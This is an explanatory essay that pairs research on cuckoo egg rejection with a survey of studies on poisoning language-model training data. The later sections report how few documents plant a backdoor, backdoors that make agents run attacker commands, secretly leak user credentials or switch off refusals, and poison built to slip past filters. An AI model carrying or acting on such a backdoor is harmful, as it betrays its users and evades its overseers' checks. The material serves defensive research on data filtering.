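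Grey bushchats behaved similarly in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*. Only one of 18 rejected a blue model egg when it was the first foreign egg in the nest, compared with six of 11 that had already rejected a plain white egg. Testing only birds that had rejected the white egg can't have favoured strict birds much, because 14 of 15 bushchats in another group also rejected it. A bigger problem is that these birds received the blue egg later in incubation, so they had had longer to study their own eggs. No group received a blue egg at that later stage without a white one first. Xu and colleagues also found that earlier experience of a foreign egg changed later decisions in American robins, a host of the brown-headed cowbird.

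Rejection can change without a change in threshold. Ye and Yang put white eggs in 16 nests of the green-backed tit, which nests in holes and has no recorded parasitism by cuckoos. The tits accepted every egg while they were laying, then rejected 15 of the 16 once they began to incubate. A female tit covers her eggs with nest material, usually moss, until the clutch is complete, so the tits probably accepted the foreign eggs at first because they couldn't see them. Ye and Yang think that hiding the eggs protects them from predators but makes the tits slower to spot a parasite's egg.

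### How hosts learn to recognise their eggs

A bird that compares a strange egg with its own must know what its own eggs look like. Lotem and colleagues tested whether great reed warblers learn this. They used breeding date as a rough guide to age, because females that breed early in the season are older on average. Early breeders rejected 27 of 32 real cuckoo eggs, while mid-season breeders rejected 12 of 37.

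In one experiment, the researchers took each egg soon after the female laid it and left a dark brown one in its place, so that she barely saw her own eggs. Eighteen of 19 early breeders still rejected the brown eggs, but only 10 of 17 mid-season breeders did. Mid-season breeders could recognise a brown egg as foreign when they had their own eggs to look at, since 12 of 13 rejected a single brown egg added at the end of laying.

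Some females were willing to incubate a whole clutch of brown eggs, and the researchers gave each of them back one of her original eggs. Three of the four early breeders then threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders did the same, and it took her three days. The early breeders, which were older, apparently remembered their eggs from previous years and needed only a reminder.

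Another experiment tested whether one nesting attempt was enough for younger birds to get better at rejecting eggs. In their first nests of the season, 22 of 32 mid-season breeders rejected a light brown egg. The researchers let other mid-season females incubate their own eggs for six days, then removed the clutch so that the females would nest again. Twenty of 22 rejected a light brown egg in the new nest. The extra time could have made these females better at rejecting eggs without any learning. But it can't explain the result of the experiment with whole clutches of brown eggs, because that experiment compared mid-season females that were all on their first clutch of the season.

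Learning slowly makes sense if a female's own eggs vary. About 19% of the clutches that Lotem and colleagues photographed contained eggs of noticeably different shades, and such clutches were more common among younger females. A bird that learned only from the first egg it laid might later throw out a darker one of its own. Lotem and colleagues conclude that young birds' tolerance is a compromise between losing eggs to cuckoos and losing them to mistakes, which supports equilibrium over evolutionary lag as the explanation for acceptance. They couldn't test this directly because they had no way to make young females reject eggs earlier and count their mistakes.

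Learning can also make a host more vulnerable, because a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its first nest might learn that egg as one of its own and accept similar eggs from then on. *Parasitic cowbirds may defeat host defense by causing rejecters to misimprint* (Strausberger and Rothstein, 2009) reports an experiment designed to produce this error. Hosts accepted cowbird eggs when they had laid only one egg of their own, but most rejected them once they had laid two or more. Mislearning could explain this result, but a bird with only one egg of its own might also accept the cowbird's because it has too little to compare it with.

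Moskát and colleagues looked for the same error in Hungarian great reed warblers, in an area where cuckoos parasitise about 64% of nests. They put a foreign egg in 34 nests before the warblers had laid, removed it if the birds hadn't, and added another of the same type once the clutch reached five eggs. Of the 34 pairs, 18 (53%) rejected the later egg, almost the same share as among pairs that had never seen an early egg (13 of 24, or 54%). If the birds had learned the early egg as their own, they should have accepted the later one more often.

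That comparison mixes birds of all ages, but mislearning is a danger mainly for first-time breeders. Moskát and colleagues knew the ages of 19 females. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted both the early and the late egg. The group rejected so few eggs that any reduction caused by mislearning would have been hard to detect. Among the 11 older females, four accepted the early egg but rejected the late one, and none did the reverse. Lasting mislearning would show up in how the first-time breeders treated similar eggs in later years, but Moskát and colleagues didn't track them for that long.

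The simplest form of the learning hypothesis also predicts that a young female who has incubated only brown eggs should treat her own as foreign. But the young females at Nagano accepted their original egg when researchers returned it. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the females might have learned to recognise it from a brief look after laying, or that birds are born with some preference for eggs like their own.

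A bird's template may describe the eggs of its species rather than its own. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, placed eggs in nests before the owners had laid, so the birds had none of their own to compare them with. The warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 with painted spots. But they accepted all 30 eggs from other Oriental reed warblers, whether these appeared before or during laying. Yan and colleagues can't rule out that the birds noticed a difference but accepted the eggs to avoid the risk of throwing out one of their own. In either case, a cuckoo whose egg matched the typical egg of this species could get past most of its defences.

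The timing of a foreign egg's arrival can matter as much as its appearance. The reed warblers that Davies describes rejected even mimetic eggs that appeared before the hosts had started laying, whereas the Hungarian great reed warblers rejected fewer foreign eggs at that stage than later.

### How many eggs a host loses by rejecting

The results from Nagano support the idea that warblers raise more young if they reject a cuckoo egg. None of the 11 nests where warblers accepted a cuckoo egg produced any warbler young. Successful nests from which the warblers or the researchers had removed the cuckoo egg produced 3.0 young on average, and successful nests that neither cuckoos nor researchers had interfered with produced 3.9. The difference between these two averages is about what one would expect from losing the one egg the cuckoo takes.

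At Nagano, a host egg disappeared along with the foreign one in only two of 57 successful ejections. That is about 0.04 host eggs lost per ejection, much less than the half an egg in the reed warbler payoffs.

Part of this gap comes from what counts as a loss. Lotem and colleagues classed seven more attempts, in which the warblers broke an egg and then abandoned the nest, as desertions. With these included, the birds broke eggs in nine of 64 attempts, or 14%. If each desertion meant permanently losing four remaining eggs, the average loss would be 0.47 eggs per attempt, almost the same as for the reed warbler. But at least 80% of great reed warblers that lost a nest built another, and these later nests were about as likely to succeed, with slightly smaller clutches. The true loss is probably much closer to 0.04 than to 0.47.

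Bird size may explain the rest, since hosts with small bills tend to find it harder to remove an egg cleanly. Cracked eggs barely affect the reed warbler's critical rate, so the disagreement matters less than it seems.

Recognition errors matter more, and these were also rare at Nagano. Lotem and colleagues saw only one case in which a bird with a foreign egg in its nest threw out its own egg instead, perhaps because the local cuckoos, which had been absent from the area 30 years earlier, did not yet lay closely matching eggs. Missing eggs and abandoned clutches in unparasitised nests put upper limits of 14% on mistaken ejections and 5% on mistaken desertions. Cuckoos parasitised about 15% of nests over the three years of the study. At that rate, with a clutch of five, Lotem and colleagues' formula favours acceptance only if rejecters make mistakes more than about 41% of the time. Experienced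 warblers at Nagano were therefore right to reject. At 1% parasitism, however, an error rate of 4% would make acceptance better.

### Signatures against a near-perfect forgery

The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, lays eggs that range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Each female lays one type all her life, and it serves as her egg signature. The African cuckoo parasitises drongos, and its eggs vary over the same range.

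Lund and colleagues measured how closely cuckoo eggs match drongo eggs at a site in southern Zambia. According to a model of bird vision, the average background colours of the two species' eggs were too similar for a drongo to tell apart. A statistical classifier correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For the cuckoo finch and its host the tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs match less closely, the figures were 87% and 73%.

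Lund and colleagues swapped eggs between drongo nests to find out which eggs drongos reject, using other drongos' eggs as stand-ins for cuckoo eggs. The birds rejected 76 of 114. The best predictor of rejection was the total difference in pattern between the foreign egg and the clutch, rather than any single feature. The researchers then used this relationship to simulate placing a randomly chosen cuckoo egg in a randomly chosen drongo nest 1,000 times, and the predicted rejection rate was 93.7%.

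They repeated the calculation for imaginary populations in which every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. Predicted rejection fell to 35.9%. Most of the drongos' protection therefore comes from differences between females' eggs.

The predicted rejection rate of 93.7% is much higher than the 67% that Lund and colleagues observed, because they deliberately gave drongos eggs that were hard to tell from the birds' own. With random eggs, they expected only about 10 acceptances in 114 trials, too few to work out what makes a drongo accept an egg. The predicted rate is an estimate for the eggs that cuckoos actually lay, based on only 28 cuckoo eggs and a statistical model that explains about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions.

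The size of the cuckoo population provides a rough check on the predicted rejection rate. At that rate, if a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos would accept 1.26 of them. Only about 20% of drongo nests survive to fledging, so she would produce one fledged chick every four years, or about two in a lifetime of eight or nine years. That would keep the population stable only if almost every chick survived to breed, which is unlikely. Yet the species is fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that cuckoos may be moving in from areas where drongos defend themselves less well. The predicted rejection rate could also be too high.

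Drongos do lose some of their own eggs by being strict. In four experiments they threw out one of their own eggs and kept the foreign one, and in two others they threw out both.

### Eggs that fall into categories

In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a host that partly escapes the usual trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances. They ran 355 experiments in southern Zambia on four species of small warbler that the cuckoo finch parasitises, again swapping eggs between nests of the same species.

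The eggs of one of these hosts, the zitting cisticola, vary in three features, each with two forms. The background is blue or white, and the markings are small speckles or large blotches, either pale or dark. Dark blotches don't occur, which leaves six combinations. Zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 eggs that differed from their own in at least one of these features, and accepted 35 of 38 that matched in all three. Tawny-flanked prinias and red-faced cisticolas lay eggs that vary continuously, while the eggs of croaking cisticolas combine continuous features with two distinct background colours.

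A female can use these categories by accepting every egg of her own type and rejecting all others. Her eggs all belong to one type, so she never throws out her own. With six equally common types and a parasite that lays at random, she would accept one foreign egg in six. More types would reduce false acceptances without causing false rejections. If a host's eggs vary continuously, no clear gap separates them from foreign eggs, so a stricter threshold always excludes more of the host's own unusual eggs.

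Dixit and colleagues used simulations to show that categories can help even a host that uses an ordinary threshold. They compared two populations with the same average egg and the same overall variation. Egg appearance followed a single bell curve in one population and had two peaks in the other. With two peaks, few eggs have an intermediate appearance, so a host can relax its threshold part of the way towards the other peak and keep more of its own eggs while accepting very few extra foreign ones.

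Each female needs to distinguish foreign eggs only from her own, which are much more uniform than those of the whole host population. This makes detection possible even if the parasite's eggs have exactly the same range of appearances as the host's. In standard signal detection theory, pooling all the hosts' eggs would then give a d′ of zero, and no threshold would do better than guessing.

In the experiments, zitting cisticolas made the fewest errors of both kinds, but their lead in spotting foreign eggs looked modest. They accepted 40% of foreign eggs, compared with about 50% for the other three species. The researchers had to use whatever eggs were available on the day, and 42% of the eggs they gave to cisticolas were of the host's own type, far more than the one in six expected by chance. Dixit and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a model of each species' decisions and applying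 it to random pairs of clutches and parasite eggs.

| Host | Foreign eggs accepted in experiments | Predicted acceptance of real parasite eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Fork-tailed drongo | 33% | 6% |
| Zitting cisticola | 40% | 15% |
| Tawny-flanked prinia | about 50% | 35% |

The cisticola figure doesn't depend much on the details of the model. If one egg in six matches, and cisticolas treat matching and non-matching eggs as they did in the experiments, they should accept about 17% of the eggs.

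The predictions are less convincing for false rejections. Cisticolas threw out their own egg in only one of 90 experiments, whereas the model predicted a rate of 11%. One likely reason is that in the model, the chance of rejection rises smoothly with the difference between two eggs, so it predicts some rejections for small differences that a bird sorting eggs by type would ignore. The observed rate is also imperfect, because every nest in the experiments contained a foreign egg, which would often have been the oddest one there. Cisticolas had the lowest observed and predicted false rejection rates, but their predicted rate was only slightly lower than that of croaking cisticolas.

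Dixit and colleagues studied only four host species, so they can't prove that categories are the cause. They argue that the obvious alternative explanations, such as sharper eyesight or more uniform clutches, should reduce one error while increasing the other. Categories may also be hard to maintain. If parasites copy only the common types, a female that lays intermediate eggs is safer than her neighbours, and the spread of such eggs would gradually fill the gaps between types.

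The protection also depends on the parasite being unable to choose its nests. Moskát and colleagues cite evidence that cuckoos in Hungary prefer great reed warbler nests where the eggs resemble their own. A parasite that could always find a matching nest would defeat a host with six egg types as easily as a host with one. A signature for training data would likewise fail against a poisoner who could read it before writing the forged data.

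## Experiments with poisoned training data

Researchers study poisoning much as biologists study egg rejection. They plant a known number of poisoned documents in a training set, train a model on it and check what the model has learned. The dose is the number of poisoned documents that must get past the filter for an attack to work, and it determines how good the filter has to be.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

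The best-known measurement of how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

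The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

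A second experiment used a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. But the attack needed more poisoned documents when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of times to learn the backdoor. If so, adding clean text would offer little protection, because it wouldn't reduce the number of those adjustments.

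The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a model into a useful assistant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in over 80% of tests after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed depends on how the developer trains the model. In one set of runs, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters.

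Souly and colleagues tested no filter, so their doses count documents that have already reached the training data. If a poisoner planted 1,000 documents like theirs, a filter with 75% recall would let 250 through, which was enough for the attack to work in their experiments, while a filter with 90% recall would let through 100, which was too few.

### Doses for more harmful behaviour

Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor in models trained as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They poisoned the pretraining data so that a trigger made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned an agent to secretly send its user's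 credentials to an attacker. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning | 50–90 | Over 80% success |
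| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Harmful compliance | Fine-tuning | About 90 | Over 90% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Leaking credentials | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Leaking credentials | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Often reached 90% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command | Pretraining | 2,500 | 1.4% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 20.0% success |

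These doses are only roughly comparable, partly because the agents in the last two rows had a full course of training on clean data after they were poisoned. Still, teaching a model an unfamiliar action seems to take more poison than changing how it writes. Complying with harmful requests is an exception, perhaps because the model can already comply and the backdoor only has to switch off its refusals.

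Hu and colleagues also define success generously. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. They reason that a real agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figures in the table are for the weaker of two kinds of trigger, with a single run at each dose. About 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0.8%, lower than 2,500 documents did, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. With the stronger trigger, which can occur naturally in users' requests, about 500,000 documents gave 92.7%. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Souly and colleagues' largest, so experiments with harder targets have not yet reached the scale of the original.

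Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. As in the pretraining experiments, the share of poisoned examples did not predict whether the attack succeeded. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. So when a borderline number of poisoned documents survives filtering, neither the poisoner nor the filter operator can be sure of the outcome.

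The clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 successfully poisoned models also misbehaved on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with five of 36 otherwise.

A bias that needs no trigger changes more gradually with the dose. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on preferences between rival companies, poison making up 0.1% of the training text moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 19.0 percentage points. A hundredth as much poison still moved it by 11.2 points, so a filter that caught 99% of the poison would have removed less than half of the effect.

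### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers give a model several rounds of further training after pretraining, and these can erase what a poisoner planted. Souly and colleagues simulated this by training their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly contradicted the backdoor, and a developer who didn't know what the poisoner wanted might choose less effective ones.

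Clean training also removed backdoors in other experiments. *Sequential Data Poisoning* reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor from the previous training stage. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor from one small model and cut its effect by more than 95% in another, but an attack designed to last survived almost intact.

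Three rounds of clean training did not remove the backdoor from the agents in Hu and colleagues' study. With the stronger trigger and the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first round, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The backdoor barely showed before those rounds because the model had not yet learned the format agents work in, so a developer who tested for it straight after pretraining would probably have missed it. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

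The two 2026 studies of pretraining had opposite results on model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor, with final success rates of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the bias. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion retained under 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that the bias had no trigger. Ordinary training data can change how a model talks about companies in general, but it never contains a trigger that appears only in the poison. The studies also used different measures of success, and their ranges of model size barely overlap, so it is too early to say whether scale helps or hurts poisoners in general.

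### Poison designed around a filter

All the experiments above put the poison straight into the training data. Others test whether a poisoner can get it past a filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, who also developed the certified limits on damage, were among the first to study attackers who plan around a filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), they designed poison that defeated outlier filters on simple classification tasks.

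Some later filters relied on the assumption that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, which Khaddaj and colleagues question. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that many existing attacks produced such a cluster. They then designed attacks that suppressed the separation and still succeeded at a high rate.

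The older attacks were probably easy to separate from clean data because their designers had no reason to make them hard to separate. Cuckoos that use dunnocks lay eggs quite unlike the host's for much the same reason. In both studies the attacker knew about the defence, but the models were classifiers, so the detection rates would be a poor guide to how well filters work on training text for language models.

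A poisoner may not need to disguise poisoned data to get it past the ordinary filters that clean up web text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poison through standard pipelines, along with clean versions of the same material. The shares of poisoned and clean material that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. The largest differences in each direction were similar, so the filters sometimes kept a larger share of the poison than of the clean material. In Graf and colleagues' test, filtering caught 94.5% of the poison but also rejected 92.8% of the clean data. These rates give a d′ of about 0.14, far below the value of 1 that represented good mimicry in the cuckoo calculations. Nobody had adapted the poison to the pipeline in either study.

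### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In most attacks, a poisoned document contains something that a careful reader could in principle find, such as a trigger or a false claim. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats, although the fine-tuning data contains no mention of them.

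Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a smaller model from the Qwen family. It almost vanished when a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4o. This suggests that the signal depends on something the teacher and student share, rather than on a meaning any reader could pick up.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found further evidence for this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. When they added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, the trait transferred more strongly, by a factor of 1.9 in one model family and 1.3 in another. They conclude that details of the parameters unrelated to meaning play a crucial part in the transfer, and that a standard audit of the data would miss the signal.

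A filter that only reads the documents should therefore flag poisoned and clean ones at about the same rate, which means a d′ of zero. Methods that use the model itself have more information, but the results so far are mixed. Hadley and Gultepe found that the parameter changes that subliminal data would cause correlate with the teacher's trait, which might help auditors. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) examines methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a model, and concludes that they do not reliably remove the trait. Masking particular tokens, so that the student does not learn from them, largely suppresses the trait.

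Subliminal learning may also be too fragile to be a good weapon. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points to evidence that the trait disappears when the student's standing instructions differ between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the original results with its models.

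### When the filter knows the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a more practical attack. Their poisoned examples are short answers to everyday requests and look like data for training a model to be concise. A model trained on them comes to favour a target that the answers never mention, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. Unlike the original effect, this one passes between different families of models. GPT-4.1, trained on data generated by Google's Gemma 3, named the target in 33% to 80% of its answers to questions about its favourite things. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

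Draganov and colleagues then tried to filter the poison out. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and another used an AI model to judge the examples. Each had two versions, one given no information about the attack and one given far more than a real defender would have. The informed judge, for example, received a full description of the method and the target.

| Filter | Recall across four targets | False-rejection rate |
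|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | Not given |
| AI judge, uninformed | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| AI judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | Not given |

The uninformed word-frequency filter had a d′ between 0.06 and 0.16, so it was barely better than discarding examples at random. The uninformed judge was worse than random, since it removed clean examples more often than poisoned ones.

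The judge's recall was low partly because the poisoner had already screened the poison. Before releasing it, Draganov and colleagues had used the same AI model to find and discard any example that hinted at the target, so the filter's judge received only poison that a very similar judge had already passed. Hosts screen cuckoo eggs in the same way, though more slowly, by throwing out the eggs they recognise and leaving the rest to hatch.

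Rewriting the data worked better than filtering it. When another model paraphrased every answer, the attack's average success on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 60% to 33% across the four targets. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates this one, although 33% is still far above the rate for clean models. They also filtered the data with a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, which eliminated the attack for one target but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three.

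Defenders could also inspect the finished model by asking it directly about its preferences. This raised suspicion in every test of the basic attack and in 30% of tests of a clean model. It was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Filters that catch poison

The filters that failed against Phantom Transfer did very well against other attacks, in which the attacker had not prepared for the filter. The word-frequency filter caught every example containing an odd trigger word and removed no clean ones. The informed judge caught all the poison in four other datasets, with a false-rejection rate of at most 0.07%. In two of these, the poison hid information in innocent-looking answers to multiple-choice questions, but the judge had the codebook.

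*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest recent results for a filter that doesn't know the attack. The filter judges each training example by its gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that the example would make to part of the model's parameters, rather than by its text. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned example trains the model on both the ordinary task and a link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

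GradSentry measures this spread using the gradient's 16 strongest directions. If p₁ to p₁₆ are their shares of the total strength, the score is

score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 have equal strength. The filter plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for a dip between a low hump and a high one, and removes every example that scores above the dip.

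Zhao and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with four question datasets and four kinds of attack, poisoning one example in ten. Recall was 100% in all 16 combinations, and the attacks' success rate fell from 50–99.5% to zero. For the main results, they report F1, which combines recall with the share of removed examples that were poisoned, rather than false-rejection rates. The F1 scores imply that the filter wrongly removed about 8–10% of clean examples in one dataset and under 1% in the other three.

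The attackers in these 16 tests did not know the filter. The filter also worked against an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to dilute the signal, though they describe a stronger one that might still be possible. All four standard attacks taught the model the same conspicuous response, a link to a malicious website, so the tests provide little evidence about poison as subtle as Phantom Transfer.

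It is also unclear how well the method would work in pretraining. Recall stayed at 100% when the share of poison fell to 1%, but that is more than 6,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. With so little poison there would be no second hump, and the filter would fall back on a fixed threshold of 0.7. Under signal detection theory, the threshold should be more tolerant when bad items are rarer, but a fixed threshold cannot adjust. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, screening 155 million documents would take one processor 36 to 90 days, or a hundred processors less than a day, although web documents take longer to screen than short questions.

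Other filters have had less success. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison that makes a model leak other people's private training data. The researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The best filter found 40% of them, an AI judge found about 4%, and several filters found none. The results include precision but not false-rejection rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for pairs of images and captions. It removed 5–10% of the data from collections with no poison, and 20% when such a collection mixed several sources. The filter scores each example on several features, and requiring the scores to agree did not eliminate these false rejections.

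A defender who has already seen a backdoor triggered has a much easier task. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers started from a prompt that triggered the backdoor and traced the response back to the training examples behind it. Their method identified poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision in a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of which were poisoned. This helps clean a dataset before retraining, but someone has to find the trigger first.

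### What disguise costs the poisoner

A parasite's egg can become less likely to survive as it comes to resemble the host's more closely, and disguising poisoned data can likewise make it less effective. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of an audit that looks for words that recur in a trained model's answers but not in the original model's. Attackers who knew how the audit worked rewrote their poison to avoid such words and used it on 12 models. The attack became less successful on all 12, by a median of 56 percentage points. It still worked on two, and the audit detected both. The test covered only one family of models, with one training run per model.

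Graf and colleagues found a similar trade-off, but only in their larger models. They wrote the same biased claims in three formats, one of which was the hardest to filter because it had no labels marking it as a question and answer. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this format had no remaining effect after fine-tuning, while the other two still shifted the model's preference by 2.2 to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it had the largest lasting effect of the three. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

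Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that poison that reads like ordinary prose worked much better than conspicuous poison. With the stronger trigger, its success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the conspicuous version. They did not run a filter, but they expect the prose version to be harder to detect as well. If they are right, a poisoner targeting agents could use poison that is both well disguised and effective.

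The disguise used in Phantom Transfer requires a much larger dose of poison. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the poison, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Poisoning 40% of the web would be difficult, but a company that buys a small fine-tuning dataset from a single supplier could receive one that is entirely poisoned.

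When an attack's success depends on the share of poison in the dataset, a filter that wrongly removes clean examples helps the poisoner by raising that share. If 40% of a dataset were poisoned, the uninformed judge would remove about 1% of the poison and 7.8% of the clean examples, and the share of poison would rise to almost 42%.

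## What filtering costs in good data

The poison filters in the experiments above wrongly removed between zero and about a tenth of the clean examples, and occasionally more. Those rates don't show what a model can no longer do as a result. A reed warbler that throws out one of its four eggs loses about a quarter of its potential brood, whichever egg it is, but documents vary far more in value. Most web pages repeat what thousands of others contain, while a few are the only source of some information.

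### Three kinds of filter

Developers screen training data for poison, dangerous subject matter and low quality. They lose something different when they reject data for each of these reasons, though people often discuss the three kinds of screening as if they were the same.

| Filter | Meant to remove | Loss from a correct rejection | Likely false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Planted documents | None | Genuine text that resembles the poison |
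| Subject matter | Dangerous knowledge | The knowledge itself, on purpose | Neighbouring subjects |
| Quality | Badly written or uninformative text | Usually little | Informal writing and dialects |

Most experiments that compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text test filters for subject matter or quality. Their results are still relevant to poison filters, because all three kinds of filter discard documents they should have kept. How far a result applies to poison filters depends on which documents were wrongly discarded.

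### Removing a dangerous subject

The most detailed measurements come from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that knew little about biology relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then in a final stage on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material.

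The simplest filter O'Brien and colleagues used was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. It removed any document containing at least two of them, or 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final-stage documents. A less strict version removed a flagged document only if a trained classifier also labelled it dangerous. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96%, even though they had set the classifier to be very strict. With a less strict threshold, this version would have removed 2.02% of the final-stage documents and 0.94% of the web documents.

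The blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous documents in a test set, and 44% of the documents it flagged there were dangerous. More than a third of that test set was dangerous, a far higher share than on the web, so a better guide to the blocklist's accuracy on the web is a sample of about 75,000 web documents that it flagged. The team used a large language model to check the sample, and it classified only 8,538 documents, or 11%, as being on the dangerous subject. If that sample is typical, the blocklist wrongly removed about 7.5% of all harmless web documents, or about 30 million.

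The next table shows the models' scores. The score for dangerous knowledge is the average of two multiple-choice tests on which guessing would give 25%. The general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | Dangerous knowledge | General score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
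| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 31.0% | 56.2% | 43.2% |

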